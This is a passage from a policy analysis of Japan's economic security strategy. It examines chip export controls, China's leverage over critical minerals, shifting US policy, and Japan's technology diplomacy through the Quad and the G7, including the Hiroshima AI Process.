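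The economists conclude that the controls have had a limited direct effect on trade and that any reduction is confined to narrow groups of products. This is reassuring for Japan's economy and suggests that Tokyo can follow Washington on the most advanced equipment while Japanese companies keep most of their Chinese business. The finding is much less informative about whether the controls slow China's chip industry or its armed forces. The economists themselves ask whether the policy is worth it if Japan's strongest companies bear the cost.

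### China's hold on materials

China can retaliate in a different part of the supply chain. Watanabe and Ikegami, in their paper for NIDS, write that "a certain country", plainly China, accounts for 98% of primary gallium production and more than 90% of graphite refining for batteries. Gallium matters for power chips and radar. Japanese firms are good at making such chips, but that helps little if they cannot get the metal. China is also on course to add nearly half of the world's new capacity for older kinds of chips, which cars and missiles still use.

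Japan has lived with this risk since China cut off rare earths in 2010. Kazuto Suzuki, who directs the Institute of Geoeconomics, told the interviewer Jordan Schneider in *Japanese Chip Policy in an "Economic National Security" Era* that people in Japan had "no enthusiasm" for economic security and were simply afraid, because a country that depends heavily on China can expect punishment. The institute's *Identifying choke points in the semiconductor supply chain* adds germanium, antimony and tungsten to the exposed materials, and warns that few companies could cope alone if China restricted one of them.

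This fear has already affected chip policy. According to Domino Theory, American lawmakers implied in a letter during the Biden administration that Japan should also restrict tools for "mature" chips of 50 to 180 nanometres. America's own export controls did not cover these tools. Tokyo worried that China would respond by cutting supplies of gallium and graphite.

China tightened its controls on rare earths in April 2025 and again in October. Its relations with Japan worsened in November, after Prime Minister Takaichi told parliament that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could create the kind of emergency in which Japan may use force. Beijing advised its citizens not to travel to Japan and stopped buying Japanese seafood. On 6 January 2026, China's commerce ministry banned exports of dual-use goods to Japan's military, and to any other Japanese user if the goods would help strengthen the military.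 The ministry also threatened legal action against people in other countries who pass such goods on to Japan. This was a version of the American re-export rules, which have no Japanese equivalent.

A dispute over Taiwan, not chip equipment, triggered these measures, so they aren't evidence that Japan provoked them by following Washington's export controls. But they show that keeping the controls narrow will not protect Japan if it quarrels with China over something else.

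Japan has responded by widening its subsidies and preparing for a supply cutoff. In June 2025 METI extended support for critical minerals to tungsten and fluorine, which chipmakers need. In February the cabinet had already approved a scheme that lets the state buy a factory and pay a private company to run it. The scheme was designed with several scenarios in mind, including a foreign export ban that leaves a plant without raw materials for so long that its owner would otherwise dispose of the equipment.

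### Washington's changing policy

The American policy that Japan followed in 2023 has become less predictable. In the Institute of Geoeconomics' *Semiconductor chokepoints define U.S.-China rivalry*, written in May 2026 after President Trump's visit to Beijing, Eiki Tagami argues that Washington's basic aim of keeping a technological lead survived the change of president. Export policy has been less consistent. After China tightened its rare-earth controls, Washington allowed conditional sales to China of Nvidia's H200, an AI chip it had generally kept from the country. Beijing in turn suspended its stricter rare-earth controls for a year, until November 2026.

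The two governments thus traded chips for minerals, and Japan had no part in the deal. It benefited from the pause in the rare-earth controls, but within about two months it faced the new Chinese ban on dual-use goods. Japan's own controls on chip equipment remained in force. An ally that adopts controls to support a common policy risks seeing Washington later relax its own controls in exchange for something the ally doesn't receive.

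Tagami's milder explanation for the H200 decision is that the United States could sell the chip and still stay ahead, because Nvidia's newer B300 reportedly performs more than twice as well. China also seems wary of depending on the H200, and has reportedly limited imported ones to applications under government control.

Trump's tariffs of April 2025 put economic pressure on allies as well as China, and Japan pledged about $550 billion of investment in the United States. Some of the money is for production linked to wafer-cutting saws, advanced materials and synthetic diamonds for future chips, all fields in which Japan hopes to be indispensable. Factories in America may strengthen the alliance and bring Japanese companies new customers, but they also give the United States a domestic supply.

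Koshino was right that closer coordination would reveal differences. The evidence that this coordination has turned Japan inward is weaker. Japan is paying for more production at home, but since 2021 METI's advisers have recommended that it agree on export control rules with small groups of countries that own the technology, rather than act alone.

### Chips, quantum and AI compared

Japan is strongest in chips, specifically the tools and materials for making them. Nikon and ASML have an overwhelming share of the market for immersion lithography machines, which print fine patterns through a layer of water. Lasertec supplies the testers for the most advanced masks. Tokyo can use these positions to influence what China can build, but doing so may weaken them. Hideki Yasuda, an analyst at Toyo Securities, told the Taipei Times that export controls would force China to develop its own machines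 over the long term. In December 2025 there were unconfirmed reports of a Chinese prototype for extreme ultraviolet lithography, the most advanced kind.

Japan relies much more on others for finished chips. The plant in Kumamoto makes chips of 12 to 28 nanometres, well behind the leading edge. The Institute of Geoeconomics notes that wafers from Kumamoto and Hiroshima still have to go abroad for the final stages of processing. Rapidus, a Japanese company that hopes to make 2-nanometre chips, has produced prototypes and is working with clients, but it must still show that it can make enough working chips per wafer. It also needs customers. Few Japanese products use such advanced chips, and Rapidus plans to make small batches of many designs, so it will be harder for it to recover its costs than for Taiwan's TSMC, which has huge orders from Apple and Nvidia.

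Quantum technology is at an earlier stage, and Japan's strength there is mostly in research. The University of Tokyo has a joint laboratory with the American company IBM, which supplied its commercial quantum computer. This gives Japanese scientists access to leading hardware but ties them to an American supplier. The Institute of Geoeconomics' *Japan needs to take the quantum-technology leap* identifies a shortage of early customers and long-term investment. Japan has no buyer like the US Department of Energy or NASA, which buy technology before there is a normal market for it. Gorman and Pugh's *Entangled Interests in Quantum Technology* (2026) calls for the United States, Japan and Europe to align their policies on innovation and economic security. It treats technical standards as part of the contest with China, and work on those standards gives Japan a chance to shape the field before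 anyone knows which machines will succeed.

Japan has less leverage in AI than in chips or quantum. Its chip tools and materials help other countries build AI hardware, but it depends on foreign companies for much of its AI expertise. The Belfer Center's *Critical and Emerging Technologies Index 2025* calls it essential for Japan to attract foreign AI companies' research centres and improve its university programmes. Digital Watch's *Japan expands strategic investment in AI, quantum computing, and drones* reports that Takaichi's government has put AI among 61 technologies and products for priority investment, and that Microsoft will spend $10 billion over four years on AI infrastructure and cybersecurity in Japan. Microsoft's investment will give Japan more computing power but also deepen its reliance on an American company. Koshino's hope that Japan will help write the norms for AI therefore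 depends more on Japan's diplomacy than on its technology.

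## What does Japan gain from the Quad and the G7?

Japan does much of its technology diplomacy in small groups. The two most important are the Quad (Australia, India, Japan and the United States) and the Group of Seven, or G7 (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Britain and the United States). Neither can order its members to do anything. Koshino does not seem to have commented publicly on either. Her closest remarks concern the rules that Japan should help write.

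### Why small groups suit Japan

In the Quad and the G7, Japan can side with other governments while keeping the United States involved. A European ally that disagrees with Washington can seek support from other NATO members, but Japan has no equivalent alliance. Koshino and Ward write that the United States built a "hub-and-spokes" system in Asia after the war, with a separate treaty for each ally. This gave Washington more leverage and left its allies without other countries that could make rules or mediate. The nearest thing to an Asian NATO, the Southeast Asia Treaty Organization, disbanded in 1977.

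Japan also fears that the United States and China will settle matters without it. According to the United States Studies Centre's *Japan and multipolarity in the Indo-Pacific*, Japan wants neither China to dominate the region nor the two powers to run it as an exclusive "G2". The recent US deal with China over chips and minerals, in which Japan had no part, was a small example of a G2 arrangement.

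Partners can also spread economic risk. After China cut off rare earths in 2010, Japanese investment supported Lynas, an Australian producer. Officials and experts from the Quad countries cited this as a success when they met in Sydney in February 2026, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Meeting the moment* (2026). But the main partners were Japan and Australia, so the case shows the value of having a partner more than that of the Quad itself.

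Koshino and Ward call Japan's record in larger bodies "mixed". In *A volatile external environment*, his introduction to the 2023 volume Koshino co-edited, Ward notes that Japan and Australia initiated the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum in 1989. Japan was also an early supporter of the ASEAN Regional Forum, a security dialogue that the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) launched in 1994. China, Russia and the United States all take part, but the forum has not managed the region's security problems as its supporters had hoped.

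Large bodies do sometimes give Japan what it wants. In 2019 the G20 agreed on principles for infrastructure investment that followed Japan's conditions, including fair procurement and sound finances. Kei Koga recounts in *Quad 3.0* that China accepted them. A small group could have agreed on such principles more easily, but they would have mattered less without China, the region's other big builder of infrastructure.

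### Koshino and Ward on rules

At the 2022 Tokyo seminar, Koshino called for Japan to lead on norms for AI and space. A practical reason to do so is that a country that helps draft early rules can influence them before others have built their industries around different ones. She also thought anti-militarism could limit Japan's ability to shape global rules on technology. This makes sense for AI and space, where many systems have both civilian and military uses and negotiators need to understand both.

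Ward expected Japan to stay active in the G7 after Abe, and pointed to its tough response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine. He described the Free and Open Indo-Pacific (FOIP), Japan's policy of promoting open trade, infrastructure and common rules, as an attempt to include small countries without making them choose between China and the West. Like Koshino, he wanted Japan to help set rules for space, and he wanted it to do the same for cybersecurity.

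### Abe's coalitions

FOIP has no treaty or membership list, so a Southeast Asian government can accept a Japanese port project or coast guard training without joining anything directed against China. But partners can also interpret the policy differently. When officials from the four Quad countries met in November 2017, Japan, Australia and the United States wanted to maintain a "rules-based order", while India preferred to speak of a free, open, prosperous and inclusive region.

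The Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), the trade agreement that Abe rescued after Trump left the original Trans-Pacific Partnership, is much firmer. It has binding rules and high standards for entry. China applied to join in 2021, and Britain's accession followed in 2023. Since new members need the consent of existing ones, Japan has a say in whether China gets in and on what terms. This is probably the most concrete influence Japan has gained from any of Abe's coalitions, and it does not depend on the United States.

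The Quad took longer. The four countries had coordinated relief after the Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004, and Abe wanted to turn that cooperation into a regular dialogue. Their officials met in Manila in May 2007. China sent all four governments a diplomatic note questioning the group's purpose, Abe resigned that September, and Australia pulled out in 2008 under Prime Minister Kevin Rudd. When Abe returned to office in 2012, he first strengthened Japan's ties with each of the other three. The Institute of Geoeconomics' *How Shinzo Abe left a legacy for Japan in geoeconomics* credits him with giving the Quad an economic role by linking it to FOIP.

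Koga argues that Japan later went from leader of the Quad to "active follower". Abe was exploring cooperation with China in 2018 and 2019, the pandemic then preoccupied his government and the next one, and the Biden administration organised the first two leaders' summits in 2021. NIDS notes a wider disagreement over whether American strategy or allied thinking drives such groups. Much of the original idea for the Quad came from Japan, though the United States later provided much of its momentum.

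### What the Quad has delivered on technology

The Diplomat's *The Growing Tech Focus of the Quad* (2022) reports that the Quad's leaders set up a working group on critical and emerging technologies at their first summit, in March 2021, to cooperate on international standards and innovation. When they met in person that September, they avoided direct references to military issues. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *The First In-Person Quad Summit* suggests that this was perhaps in deference to India, which follows a policy of non-alignment. Technology was easier for all four countries to discuss, though the foundation expects common work on 5G and AI to help their armed forces operate together in the long run.

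Japan has gained most visibly from Open RAN, a way of building mobile networks that lets an operator combine radio equipment from different suppliers. Operators of conventional networks usually depend on one supplier, such as China's Huawei. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes how Japan has used the Quad to encourage other countries to adopt Open RAN while Japanese companies prepare to sell it. In 2024 the network operator NTT Docomo and the equipment maker NEC announced an Open RAN joint venture.

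A Quad report also found that Open RAN's security risks did not differ significantly from those of conventional networks. The report is weak evidence on security because a Japanese ministry commissioned and paid for it and Japanese companies helped write it. It better illustrates how a small group of countries can present one member's industrial policy as an international one.

The Quad has deployed Open RAN in Palau, a Pacific island state of fewer than 20,000 people. In July 2025 the four governments said they would learn from Palau and consider further deployments, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *FACT SHEET, 2025 Quad Foreign Ministers' Meeting* (2025).

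The Quad has achieved less on chips and AI. In 2023 its members signed a memorandum on a network for dealing with disruptions to chip supplies. By February 2026 one participant in Sydney thought the Quad should reassess whether it was still fit for purpose, since demand had surged and production capacity was tight. The Diplomat's *The Quad’s Role Amid China-US Tech Competition* (2025) argues for closer cooperation on AI and semiconductors. However, the main AI project in the July 2025 fact sheet is research on using AI, robots and sensors in farming. This hardly affects Japan's position between the United States and China, though it may well help farmers.

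Minerals have since become central to the Quad's economic work. In the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Joint Statement from the Quad Foreign Ministers' Meeting in Washington* (2025), the ministers warned that relying on one country for processing exposes industry to coercion and price manipulation. They launched a Critical Minerals Initiative to find other suppliers, recover metals from electronic waste and attract private investment. Almost eleven months later, in New Delhi, they launched a framework for the initiative. The Tribune's *Japan backs stronger Quad cooperation on energy, critical minerals* reports that Japan's foreign minister, Toshimitsu Motegi, called it a very important step and said concrete cooperation would follow. New suppliers could reduce Japan's dependence in the long run, but they would not replace metals that China withheld in the near term.

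The Quad carried out some of its more routine plans in 2025. Its members' coast guards sailed together for the first time, India hosted a conference on ports, and the four countries held a field exercise for moving disaster relief. But the leaders' summit that the ministers had expected in India that year did not take place. When the ministers met in Manila in July 2026, they were still trying to build momentum for a summit, according to Jiji Press' *Quad Foreign Ministers Agree to Deepen Cooperation with ASEAN* (2026).

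The participants in Sydney wanted the Quad to succeed, but they agreed that it had struggled to deliver on many of its announcements and needed a shorter agenda. They also said that officials get little recognition for meeting in working groups every month.

### The G7 since Hiroshima

Japan has belonged to the G7 since 1975 and is its only Asian member. Yuichi Hosoya, a Japanese scholar of international politics, says in The Diplomat's *Yuichi Hosoya on Japan's G7 Summit* (2023) that the group has exemplified Japan's identity as a liberal democracy. Japan also gains practical power when it holds the presidency, which rotates each year. The host proposes the agenda, starts negotiations among the leaders' personal representatives and drafts the final communiqué, according to the Institute of Geoeconomics' *Why the G7 has significance as a collective economic defense mechanism*.

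Japan used its G7 presidency in 2023 to make economic security a main topic, with its own session at the Hiroshima summit. The leaders created a Coordination Platform on Economic Coercion, through which members share warnings, consult and explore joint responses when a country uses trade to apply political pressure. Coercion achieves less if several economies help the target. But the members did not promise to buy the target's goods or to retaliate together, so a country facing what Japan faced in 2010 would still have to persuade the others to act.

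The G7 also gives Japan European partners who share its caution. CSDS's *After Hiroshima* (2023) describes Japan and the European Union as concerned about China but not overtly hostile to it, and worried about American over-reach. At Hiroshima, the leaders said they wanted to reduce risks in their economic ties with China, not cut those ties. This suited Japan, which trades heavily with China.

On AI, the summit started the Hiroshima AI Process, which came closest to what Koshino had called for the year before. In October 2023 the G7 agreed on guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Under the code, companies should test their systems for risks before and after release, and report publicly on what the systems can and cannot do. Japan then set up a group of supporting countries that extends well beyond the G7. In 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation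 and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, began publishing companies' own reports on how they apply the code. Japan therefore helped write a norm that outlasted its G7 presidency, though companies face no penalty for ignoring it.

Italy's summit in 2024 kept the AI process and economic coercion on the agenda. Canada's in 2025 produced an action plan on critical minerals, which carried forward Japan's concern with supply chains. Its statement on AI focused more on helping governments and small businesses use the technology. President Trump left that summit early, and the leaders issued several short statements instead of a long communiqué like Hiroshima's. By mid-2026 an article from the Japan Economic Foundation described the G7 as "sidelined" by America's retreat from multilateral institutions. That somewhat overstates the change in AI and minerals, where work continued,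 but it fairly describes the group's loss of political weight.

### Divergent interests and American commitment

Members of each group have different priorities. Before the Hiroshima summit, Schneider-Petsinger (2023), in *Five priorities for G7 to strengthen economic security*, saw Japan's presidency as a chance to narrow the G7's differences on economic security. In the Quad, Indian domestic politics has held back cooperation on technology. Subsidies also cause difficulty because each government wants the factories at home. Igata (2024), in *Balancing the resilience and innovation of Quad critical technology supply chains*, wants the members to cooperate on subsidies and stop protectionism from spreading in the name of resilience.

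American policy is a bigger problem for Japan, which joined partly to keep the United States engaged. The United States Studies Centre's *How the Quad can deliver in a new strategic era* says tensions between India and the United States under Trump have threatened decades of quiet diplomacy. It quotes an Australian analyst who in November 2025 called the Quad "either dead or on life support". Howe's *Geopolynomics and Japan* cites a related criticism that small groups can make it harder for second-tier powers such as Japan to set the agenda.

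Japan can partly protect itself against Washington losing interest in trade or minerals by working in groups without the United States. The CPTPP is the main example. *Japan Makes Control of Emerging Technologies a Priority* reports that Japan also started a Supply Chain Resilience Initiative with Australia and India in April 2021 to find weak points in production networks. Such groups could not replace American military protection, chips or AI.

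### Southeast Asian opinion

The Quad could also hurt Japan in Southeast Asia if it looks like an alliance against China. Koga pointed out in 2022 that the Quad governments all supported ASEAN's central role in the region but had not explained how the Quad and ASEAN should divide their work. The participants in Sydney said that the Quad label can be unhelpful in Southeast Asia, and that smaller countries prefer to receive programmes from individual governments. Coordination would still help, because all four Quad countries have sometimes offered English-language training to the same country.

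Japan's large lead over China in the ISEAS–Yusof Ishak Institute's 2021 survey fits a longer pattern. SWP, a German research institute, reports that the annual survey consistently shows Japan as the outside power that Southeast Asia's political elites trust most, far ahead of the United States, the European Union and China. The survey doesn't cover ordinary citizens, and trust in Japan does not necessarily extend to the Quad. But membership does not seem to have hurt Japan much, since it kept its lead while the Quad was growing. Because Southeast Asian elites trust Japan so much more than the United States, Japan probably brings the Quad more goodwill than it gains from membership.
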